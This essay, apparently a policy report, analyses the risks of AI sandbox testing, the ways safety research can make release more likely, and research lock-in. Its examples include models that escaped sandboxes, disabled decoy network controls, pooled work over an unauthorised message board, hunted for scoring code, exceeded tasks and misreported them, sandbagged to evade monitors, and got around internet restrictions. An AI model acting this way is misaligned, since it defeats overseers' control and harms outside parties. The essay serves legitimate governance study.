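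A clean test record, like a series of harmless publications, cannot rule out a serious risk. If each run had a 0.3 percent chance of an escape, a laboratory would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without one.

The formula also assumes independence, which fails if the runs share a fault. If a sandbox has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, and each run has a 10 percent chance of escaping a faulty one, the average risk per run is still 0.1 percent. But the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent, and if the sandbox is faulty, around 100 runs will escape. Irregular describes the cases at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue, so anyone who counts them as four separate failures will overestimate how often such faults occur and underestimate how far a single one can spread.

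Agents that communicate break the assumption in a more dangerous way. Suppose an agent needs to make three separate discoveries to get out, and has a 10 percent chance of making each one. Alone, it has a 0.1 percent chance of making all three. If twenty agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets out is about 2 percent. But if they share what they find, only one of them needs to make each discovery. The chance that at least one of the twenty makes a particular discovery is 88 percent, so the group has about a 68 percent chance of making all three, even though each agent is no more capable than before.

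*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. OpenAI concluded that the board let the agents pool work from runs that should have had no contact, which made them much more capable together than any one agent. Some agents read the board but declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

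Agents can also communicate across runs that take place at different times. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Wiping each sandbox between runs would not have prevented this, because the material was outside the sandboxes. A reviewer estimating the risk of a large test therefore needs to know what the agents in different runs can all read and write, as well as how many runs the testers plan.

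### Isolation against realism

The safest sandbox would be a computer with no network connection and nothing real on it, but a test there shows little about how a model behaves when it can search the web, install software and write to strangers. AISI allowed internet access because its agents needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have the same access.

Isolation can also spoil a test if the model detects it. After the first incident at Epoch, Trajectory Labs moved its agents to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and found their way back to the real site. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself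 that the internet was simulated. Making imitation companies more convincing gives a model less reason to treat a real one as out of bounds.

Deciding whether to test with safeguards on involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. Testing with those protections on would put fewer outsiders at risk, but it would not show what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

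Testers could measure a model's maximum abilities on a closed network with the safeguards off, then study its everyday behaviour on the live internet with the safeguards on. Neither test would cover a model on the live internet with its safeguards off, which is the combination AISI used. An applicant who wants to test that combination should have to explain why the information is worth the risk to people outside the test. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and it is building finer controls on what its agents can reach.

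Decoys are another way to keep some realism. In one set of runs without any network, Trajectory Labs gave agents a mock control that appeared to block their connection. The agents disabled it in all three complete runs. Because the control was fake, they reached nobody, but the testers still learned that the agents would try to disable such a control. The method will work less well on models that can recognise a decoy.

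### When a test becomes training material

A test environment and a training environment both have a task, a place to attempt it and a program that scores the result. The developer only records the score in a test, but uses it as the model's reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses sandboxes for both testing and training. A company that has built a difficult hacking test could therefore train a model on it with little extra work, and a project funded to measure a dangerous ability would then improve that ability.

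Faults in an environment also matter more in training than in testing. OpenAI later found that, during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code instead of doing their tasks. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in its cybersecurity tests. Testers can throw out a score that a model got by cheating, but if the model is rewarded for cheating in training, the habit stays in its weights after the developer deletes the environment. The developer would then have to train the habit out or return to an earlier copy of the model.

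Reuse can also serve safety. Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed passwords or meet persuasive fellow agents. It also wants them to stop when a task is broken or impossible. This is a sensible response, since the 898 tasks in the July test included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

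But a scenario is a weaker test of a model once the developer has trained the model on it. Good behaviour might mean the model has learned general restraint, or only what to do in that case. Developers can hold back some environments and never train on them, much as Goodfire proposes keeping some interpretability methods for testing. A reviewer can ask the applicant which environments will be held back and who would have to agree before anyone trained on them.

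### The case for testing anyway

Most tests leave no known trace outside the sandbox. Anthropic's reviewers identified no breach in 141,000 of their 141,006 runs, and AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122. Anthropic defends testing before release by arguing that nobody yet knows what a new model can do. Developers use the results to choose safeguards. Without the tests, customers and strangers would be the first to encounter whatever the tests would have found. Keeping the model private would not remove the danger, since its developer may use it every day. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

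The difference in scale between a test and a public service strengthens this argument. Suppose a model does something harmful in one session out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 percent chance of causing that harm, while a public service with a million sessions a day would cause it about ten times daily. But the test also has about a 99 percent chance of missing the behaviour. Testing protects the public best against behaviour that is common enough to appear in a few thousand runs, or that testers can provoke on purpose.

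Comparing the tests of 2026 with untested release also makes them look more acceptable than they were. Testers had switched protections off and were often asking models to attack something, so a single run could be more dangerous than an ordinary customer's session. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked everything its test models did. The realistic alternative to a risky test is often a better-contained test that someone watches live, rather than the release of an unexamined model.

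The people who bear the risk of a test don't necessarily receive the benefit. OpenAI wanted the results of its cybersecurity test, but Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers. Like the mining company with its bond, a laboratory could set money aside for outsiders' clean-up costs before it runs a test that might reach them. The bond would pay for rebuilt machines and give the laboratory a reason to look for damage early, while repairs are still cheap, but it would not recover anyone's private data.

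## Checking whether safety results make deployment more likely

A study can endanger the public even if nothing escapes its sandbox and nobody publishes its findings, because the developer may use the results to decide whether to release a model. If the developer accepts more risk than society would, successful safety research can lead it to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have withheld.

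Developers may accept more risk than is good for society because they bear only part of the harm. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and benefit society by $5 billion in total. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, but the company could lose no more than its own value, $20 billion. On average, the company gains from a release if the chance of disaster is below 10 percent (2/20), whereas society gains only if it is below 5 percent (5/100). At 8 percent, the company would release the model even though society would lose on average.

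### When a safer model adds risk

Suppose a model has a 12 percent chance of causing a disaster if its developer releases it, and research cuts that to 8 percent. A cautious developer who accepts up to 10 percent would have withheld the original model but now releases the improved one, which adds 8 percentage points of risk. A bolder developer who accepts up to 15 percent would have released the model anyway, so the research lowers the risk by 4 points.

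A reviewer may not know which developer will use the research. If *q* is the probability that it is the bolder one, the expected change in risk is

8(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 8 − 12*q*

percentage points, which is zero when *q* is 2/3. Counting harm alone, the research is worth doing only if the developer is more than twice as likely to be bold as cautious. In general, the break-even probability is the risk after the research divided by the risk before it. Research that cut the risk from 12 to 3 percent would need a *q* of only 25 percent.

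Some developers would refuse even an 8 percent risk, so the research would not change their decision. To include them, suppose the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 percent. A model with a 16 percent risk then has a 20 percent chance of release, so the expected risk to the public is 3.2 percent. If research cuts the model's risk to 12 percent, the chance of release doubles and the expected risk rises to 4.8 percent. A further cut to 8 percent leaves the expected risk at 4.8 percent, and a cut to 4 percent returns it to 3.2 percent. Early progress therefore raises the expected risk in this example, and further progress is needed to undo the increase.

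The table shows how the break-even probability changes under other assumptions. The cases with a rival assume that each model could cause a disaster independently of the other.

| Assumption | Change with the cautious developer (points) | Change with the bolder developer (points) | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm counts | +8 | −4 | 67 percent |
| Release has benefits worth 5 points of risk | +3 | −4 | 43 percent |
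| Without the research, the cautious developer would release a year later at 6 percent risk | +2 | −4 | 33 percent |
| A rival releases a model with 12 percent risk either way | +7.0 | −3.5 | 67 percent |
| The same rival also uses the research | +3.4 | −7.2 | 32 percent |
| A rival releases a model with 12 percent risk only if the developer holds back | −4 | −4 | None, since research always helps |

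The benefits are worth 5 points because $5 billion is 5 percent of the cost of a disaster. The case for the research is stronger if the cautious developer would soon have released anyway, since the research then only brings the release forward. But the delay might have made the later model safer. Without the research, a developer running out of money might instead have raised its risk limit from 10 to 12 percent and released the original model, in which case the research would have prevented 4 points of risk.

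A rival that will release regardless doesn't change the break-even, but one that adopts the research lowers it by more than half. Publishing the research can therefore strengthen the case for doing it, as long as publication doesn't also add capabilities. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies on rivals adopting safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that other companies can use published safety techniques and will copy responsible practices to attract staff. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

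Delaying a model may achieve little if a rival releases one in the meantime. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway.

Safety research can also lead to a release by making a product good enough to sell. Few firms would buy a bookkeeping assistant that invents one invoice in fifty. If researchers fix that fault, thousands of firms may give the assistant access to their bank accounts, where a rarer fault that nobody has studied could do far more damage.

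### What the racing models assume

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of how developers trade safety against speed. They disagree about whether cheaper safety reduces risk, largely because they assume different things about what a developer can do with it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the best-known model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each developer chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its system will avoid disaster. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model has no threshold for release. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind losing.

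Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would also be about *s* − Δ. The leader therefore stays ahead only if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means its safety level can be at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

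If research halves the speed a developer gives up for each unit of safety, the same lead allows twice as much safety, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. In this model, research always either helps or has no effect because some developer always releases, so every developer behaves like the bolder one in the earlier example.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models developers who also choose how powerful to make their systems. A developer with a better safety technique can keep its system the same and enjoy the lower risk, or build a more powerful system and give up some of that reduction. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. If research cuts a system's risk from 12 to 8 percent and competition pushes the developer to add power until the risk is 12 percent again, the public is no safer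 than before.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains when companies are likely to respond to safety improvements by building more powerful systems. Companies that care little about safety may already be building the most powerful systems they can afford, so a new safety technique lowers their risk without letting them add power. Somewhat more careful companies have room to add power, and competition can lead them to add enough to cancel out a small safety improvement. Research could leave total risk higher than before only under two restrictive assumptions, so Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety technique makes more powerful systems possible, which would let even companies that care little about safety offset some of the safety gain.

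Modeling Cooperation mentions seatbelts and bicycle helmets as cases where risk compensation usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. These examples only illustrate the idea, since drivers don't compete for a market worth billions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides closer evidence. Participants played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that the limit on how much risk a developer will accept can change during a race. However, the experiment didn't test risk compensation directly, and volunteers have much less at stake than companies.

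A shared danger can also hold competitors back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face the same risk of disaster as they advance. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Safety research that lowered the risk could therefore restart a race between firms that had been holding back, much as it leads the cautious developer to release. Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

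In other models, the same support can have opposite effects on different developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu helped to write, examines how cheaper computing power affects safety. The effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. Under many conditions, a subsidy does more good if it goes to the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will not give up as much safety to compete.

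Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes an alternative to a fixed limit on risk. A developer may be willing to give up only a certain amount of usefulness for safety, and choose the measures that reduce risk most within that limit. If safety measures then require giving up less usefulness, the developer can reduce risk further, but its decision whether to release doesn't change. Such a developer behaves like the bolder one, so the threshold argument does not apply to it.

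Research has less influence in either direction if the developer would have done it anyway. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. Outside researchers can therefore add the most where the supplier has the least reason to pay for safety work, but their work there is also more likely to determine whether a model is safe enough to release.

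### Two OpenAI models

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is an example of safety work permitting a deployment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said on 7 August 2026 it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company nevertheless judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

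Safety research contributed to those safeguards. For its previous model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added classifiers that read the model's internal activity to detect cyber abuse, much as Prasad and colleagues used probes to look for false claims. The company then improved its refusal training. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

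OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. A partial release like this can avoid some of the harm described in the threshold argument, because the developer can withhold the most dangerous functions and still earn money from the rest.

It is much harder to know what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had failed their tests. Even while it was pausing work in August, the company said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The research may have led OpenAI to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, or it may only have shortened the delay. OpenAI could also have released a more restricted version or changed its rules, as it did in 2025 when it allowed itself weaker requirements in response to a competitor.

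Tests prevented the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a time. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authorised tasks, misreported what it had done, and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

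Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. That progress contributed to the problem, because a more persistent model is more useful but may also keep working when it should stop and ask for permission.

What would have happened without the tests is easier to judge for GPT-6.1 Astra because it had a planned launch month. It would probably have gone on sale in October. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Eight days before the cancellation, an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, and the company had then stopped training and testing its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside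 safety checks. The cancellation did put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic launched a new model the same day.

OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further training, so the tests may have led to a safer release later instead of no release. If OpenAI sells the retrained model, the threshold argument will apply again, because safety work will have brought the model within the company's limit.

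The two decisions don't show what that limit is. The decision on GPT-6 Astra depended largely on cyberattacks, while the one on GPT-6.1 Astra depended on honesty and staying within permissions. If OpenAI had measured both models on one scale of risk, its limit would lie somewhere between them. OpenAI may also have become stricter between the two decisions, after the agent's escape.

### Anthropic's new rule for pausing

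Anthropic made its limit on training and deploying models depend partly on its competitors. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with narrower ones for "highly capable" models. The main test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

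If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it believes it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts one better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

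As in the table's last row, the company reasons that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. But this argument is easy to abuse, since every company can point to the others. In the earlier example, the five companies each justified a release by what a rival would have done. Anthropic's policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' risks.

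A fixed rule can also discourage honest measurement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, declaring that a capability threshold had been crossed could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Loosening the consequences reduces that temptation but also makes a worrying result less certain to stop anything.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. A participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026).

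Anthropic has since used that freedom to pause some of its work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its summer incidents. On 30 November it paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic described the six-week delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular danger. These pauses show that Anthropic still held back under looser rules, but not whether it would have paused earlier or for longer under the old policy.

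### When a test becomes a target

Developers can compare only a model's measured risk with their limit, because they don't know its true risk. Suppose engineers train a model until its measured risk falls from 12 to 8 percent, but its true risk falls only to 11. A cautious developer who releases the model because of the test result adds 11 points of risk, while the training removes only 1 point if the developer would have released the model anyway. The break-even *q* rises from 67 to 92 percent (11/12), so the research reduces expected risk only if the developer was almost certain to release anyway.

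Safety tests can mislead even when no one cheats. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. If a larger model scores better on such a benchmark only because it is more capable, its developer can report safety progress without having done any safety work.

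An improvement on a safety benchmark can be valuable even if scores on the benchmark correlate highly with capability. A medical assistant that gives fewer dangerous answers because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. But developers already have commercial reasons to make that improvement, so it is a weak justification for a safety grant. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave models random scores would have one too.

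The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have measured something besides capability, because the model was more persistent than its predecessor but less honest about its work. GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret. In an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks, with tempting shortcuts through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcuts in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that AISI found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of misconduct OpenAI tested for without becoming equally restrained elsewhere, but differences in safeguards and tasks could also explain the results.

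Good safety results are weaker evidence if a model can hide its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Few users would give that instruction, but the findings show that fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour, poorer detection or both.

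Developers can choose targets that are harder to meet with little effort. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many serious ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. Its automated system had to find real weaknesses to meet it. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparison depended on how hard the outside participants had tried. Meeting the goal also does not show how many weaknesses remain.

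The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that legislators could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He supports independent audits but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they were good enough. An auditor without the power to reject a report could expose a bad argument but not prevent the release.

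OpenAI has proposed common thresholds so that careful developers do not lose out to careless ones. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company would measure capability partly by perplexity. Shared thresholds would make it harder for companies to justify a release by pointing to one another. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking or long tasks without improving its perplexity, so under a limit on perplexity alone, companies could still race to improve those abilities.

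## Checking whether a research programme can still be stopped

A reviewer can correctly judge every step of a research programme to be reversible while the programme as a whole becomes too hard to stop, because the steps come to depend on one another. For example, a laboratory can let a newly hired chemist go with a few months' pay. Ten years later, its instruments, its students' theses and two neighbouring laboratories may all rely on the chemist's methods.

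Suppose undoing any one step on its own would cost $1 million, and each pair of steps adds $0.2 million because people have built the work from one into the other. Stopping after *n* steps and returning to the start then costs, in millions of dollars,

*n* + 0.2 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Undoing all the steps would cost $19 million after ten steps and $58 million after twenty. Someone who reviewed the steps separately would have expected $10 million and $20 million. Undoing only the twentieth step would cost $4.8 million, so the programme looks reversible to anyone who compares this year with last year.

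People have argued about this problem longest in solar geoengineering. The best-known proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, or spraying tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that computer modelling will lead to small outdoor tests, then larger ones, until the world is using a technology that nobody properly decided to use.

### McKinnon's four feedbacks

In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon gives the most detailed account of how research could lead a society to deploy a technology. She considers a society locked in to a technology when it keeps the technology because abandoning it would cost too much, rather than because of its benefits. She describes four feedbacks that could cause lock-in, all related to the increasing returns in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

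McKinnon begins with economies of scale. A programme is expensive to start, and once it has funding, it becomes harder to fund better alternatives. She adds that small outdoor tests can't establish how the technology would affect the climate, so at some point the only remaining test is to use it on the whole planet. A second programme could not run its own global test at the same time, because the first would already be using the same atmosphere.

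Learning effects add to the established programme's advantage, because its researchers keep improving their technology, which weakens the case for funding work on another. Adaptive expectations also make a programme harder to stop, because people tend to prefer what they are used to. Children born during a long global test might not miss the clear blue skies their parents remember. Coordination effects arise between countries. The more programmes exist abroad, the more each government gains by speeding up its own, as in the nuclear arms race.

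Suddenly ending a long deployment would be dangerous. The particles fall out of the air within months or a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so the warming that the particles had offset would return quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.02°C a year and the particles cancel all of it. Stopping after one year would bring back 0.02°C of warming, and stopping after fifty years would bring back 1°C. If that 1°C returned over five years, the planet would warm ten times as fast as it would have without the particles. Each yearly decision to continue adds only 0.02°C to the eventual shock. A war or a natural disaster could force a stop at any time.

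A slow phase-out would avoid most of this damage. McKinnon accepts that the severity depends on how long deployment lasts, how far countries cut emissions in the meantime, and how well people and ecosystems have adapted. So a short, weak global test would be much less of a trap than she fears a long one would be, if someone could end it on time, but her four feedbacks are reasons to doubt that anyone would.

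McKinnon concludes that no stage of research, including modelling and laboratory work, should be automatically exempt from oversight. Early choices matter most in a self-reinforcing process, and exempting the early stages would leave out the period when research is easiest to stop. She calls for rules that let someone slow or stop a programme quickly and with minimal loss, and for a body that continuously looks for signs of lock-in, but not for a moratorium. Early on, a funder could withhold money or an ethics board could refuse approval. If research had gone much further, governments might need a treaty against large field experiments, similar to the nuclear test bans.

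In her view, running the programme without these provisions would wrong future people even if all went well, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver hits no one.

The provisions can also burden researchers. A modelling study by two doctoral students would need little more than a yearly review of its funding and of what has developed around it, but a body with wide powers and a vague brief could demand much more. The legal scholar Edward Parson, writing in Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*, warns that some proposed controls, such as requiring a binding international agreement before any research begins, would amount to a ban. McKinnon's demand is milder because it allows research as long as someone can stop it. Parson himself reports near-unanimous support for fixed points at which a programme must be reassessed and possibly ended.

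### Whether research has to end in use

In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, the philosopher Daniel Callies (2019) divides the slippery-slope argument into two premises: research will lead to deployment, and there are decisive moral reasons never to deploy. He doubts both. Only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development. Even a finished technology may go unused, since South Africa built a working nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. As for the second premise, there are serious reasons against deployment, but whether they outweigh the reasons for it depends partly on side effects that only more research can establish.

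These examples show that deployment is not inevitable, but few people need to claim that it is. They are also a poor guide to how likely deployment is, because drug companies screen many compounds and expect to drop most of them, and regulators can refuse the rest, whereas geoengineering has a handful of candidates and, when Callies wrote, had no regulator. Callies wanted a regulator that could withhold approval between stages, and a second research team to look for faults in the first team's work.

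Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, offers a better version of the worry. He takes "institutional momentum" to mean that decision-makers would not respond enough to moral reasons against deployment. The worry then depends on whether bad news would lead people to stop the programme, rather than on how often research leads to use.

Two imaginary programmes show the difference. Each is equally likely to find that the technology is safe or that it is dangerous. The first leads to deployment 40 percent of the time if the finding is "safe" and never if it is "dangerous". The second leads to deployment 20 percent of the time whatever the finding. Both have a 20 percent chance of deployment overall, so Callies's question has the same answer for both. But only the second could put a dangerous technology into use, and the chance of that is 10 percent.

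Andow also lowers the standard of proof by applying a precautionary principle, under which a credible threat of catastrophe justifies precautions even if nobody can quantify it. The IPCC reported in 2022 that there was "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope. For Andow, the relevant question is whether the threat is credible, and experts can all agree that it is while disagreeing about whether the disaster will happen.

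Parson's main objection is that there is often no other option. If researchers hold back, a desperate government might deploy an untested technology, or the world might suffer climate damage that the technology could have reduced. These threats are credible too. Andow does not defend any particular precautionary principle, and his argument supports regulating research until the institutions are trustworthy more clearly than it supports having no research. McKinnon responds to the fear of untested use by arguing that a ruthless regime might do more harm with a well-tested technology, because the technology would be more likely to work.

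Tang (2023) distinguishes the slippery slope, which is a process, from lock-in, which is a state it can lead to. Either can occur without the other. He lists five ways in which early research could lead to deployment: falling costs combined with reluctance to waste past spending, growing acceptance among the public and officials, shifts in who holds power, hype, and a series of small technical advances. The list is useful to a reviewer because the remedies differ. For example, an independent cost estimate might reduce hype but would not counter a new lobby.

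Tang also thinks that some lock-in is desirable, because deliberately entrenching something is better than letting feedback loops run unchecked. For example, governments might entrench a limit on the size of outdoor tests before any industry exists to oppose it. A limit that is hard to repeal would also be hard to correct if it proved too strict, so this advice moves the problem of reversibility from the technology to the rules.

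### The record of solar geoengineering research

Geoengineering research has been easier to stop than to sustain. For *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (2018), Bellamy and Healey brought 16 experts to London for a day to imagine how four technologies might develop over twenty years. Two would reflect sunlight and two would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Because the experts foresaw so many technical and political obstacles, Bellamy and Healey described the research as an uphill struggle. They recommended incentives for it but still wanted flexibility built in as the technologies developed.

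One day of discussion among 16 people, most of them British, is weak evidence about the next twenty years. One of the two groups that considered stratospheric aerosols thought the risks serious enough to rule them out and doubted that anyone would ever use them, yet its members expected research to continue and thought perhaps it should. They may have valued the knowledge for its own sake, but their expectation also supports the critics, because institutional momentum would keep research going even after its own experts had rejected the product.

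Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker (2021) rely on past events instead of scenarios in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*. Their strongest case is ocean iron fertilisation, the idea of feeding algae iron so that they absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the deep sea. It raised much the same fears in the 1990s. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on how well it worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers turned to other methods. In a later study, fewer than 10 percent of experts who favoured a mix of carbon-removal methods wanted to include it.

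This is the kind of evidence Andow's version calls for, since interest fell after the bad news. However, much of that news was that the method might not work, which puts off investors and governments as well as ethicists. A technology that cools the planet effectively but harms some regions would be a harder test, because the countries that benefited would still want it.

Their other case is Britain, where the Royal Society recommended £100 million for research on climate engineering in 2009. The government funded three projects on reflecting sunlight, which ended in 2014, and it had not renewed them by 2021. British emissions fell by over 30 percent in the meantime. Few people depended on these small projects, so their end shows only that research can be stopped early. The break was also temporary. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research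 on cooling the climate, including plans for small outdoor experiments.

The best-known attempt at an outdoor test was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. The researchers planned to release one or two kilograms of particles from a balloon over northern Sweden and measure how they behaved. Nobody expected the release to harm the environment. The team first wanted to test its equipment by flying the balloon without particles, and planned to consult local people only before the second flight. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami, objected, and the equipment flight was postponed in 2021. According to *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* (2024), the researchers later gave up the plan after years of preparation, and members of the project's independent advisory committee published an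 analysis stressing the need to talk to local people first.

McKinnon had expected a Harvard field experiment within a year or two. Its cancellation, despite years of work and a famous university's backing, is some evidence that such research can still be stopped. But SCoPEx ended before it had released anything, and it had no customers or working technology to defend. Its opponents also did not show that the particles were dangerous, and a programme that stops because of protest may be no more responsive to evidence than one that protest can't stop.

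Solar geoengineering research continued after the Harvard team cancelled its balloon experiment. *Geoengineering* (Lazard, Bissett and Dyke, 2025) describes growing interest in the technology a year later, and Geoengineering Monitor, a site critical of it, reports that funding for solar geoengineering rose sharply in 2025. Cancelling one experiment could not have restored a world without such research, even if the team had wanted that.

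### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies have far more money, staff and customers than any geoengineering programme, so their pauses in 2026 are a harder test of whether research can be stopped. The first three pauses in the table followed incidents in which agents got past their restrictions.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Its largest planned run, also on hold, began on 28 August |
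| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | It launched a new model on 22 September |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Most training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days for reinforcement learning and internal use | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | It plans to start in January if safety work is satisfactory |
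| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | The hold was still in place in early December |

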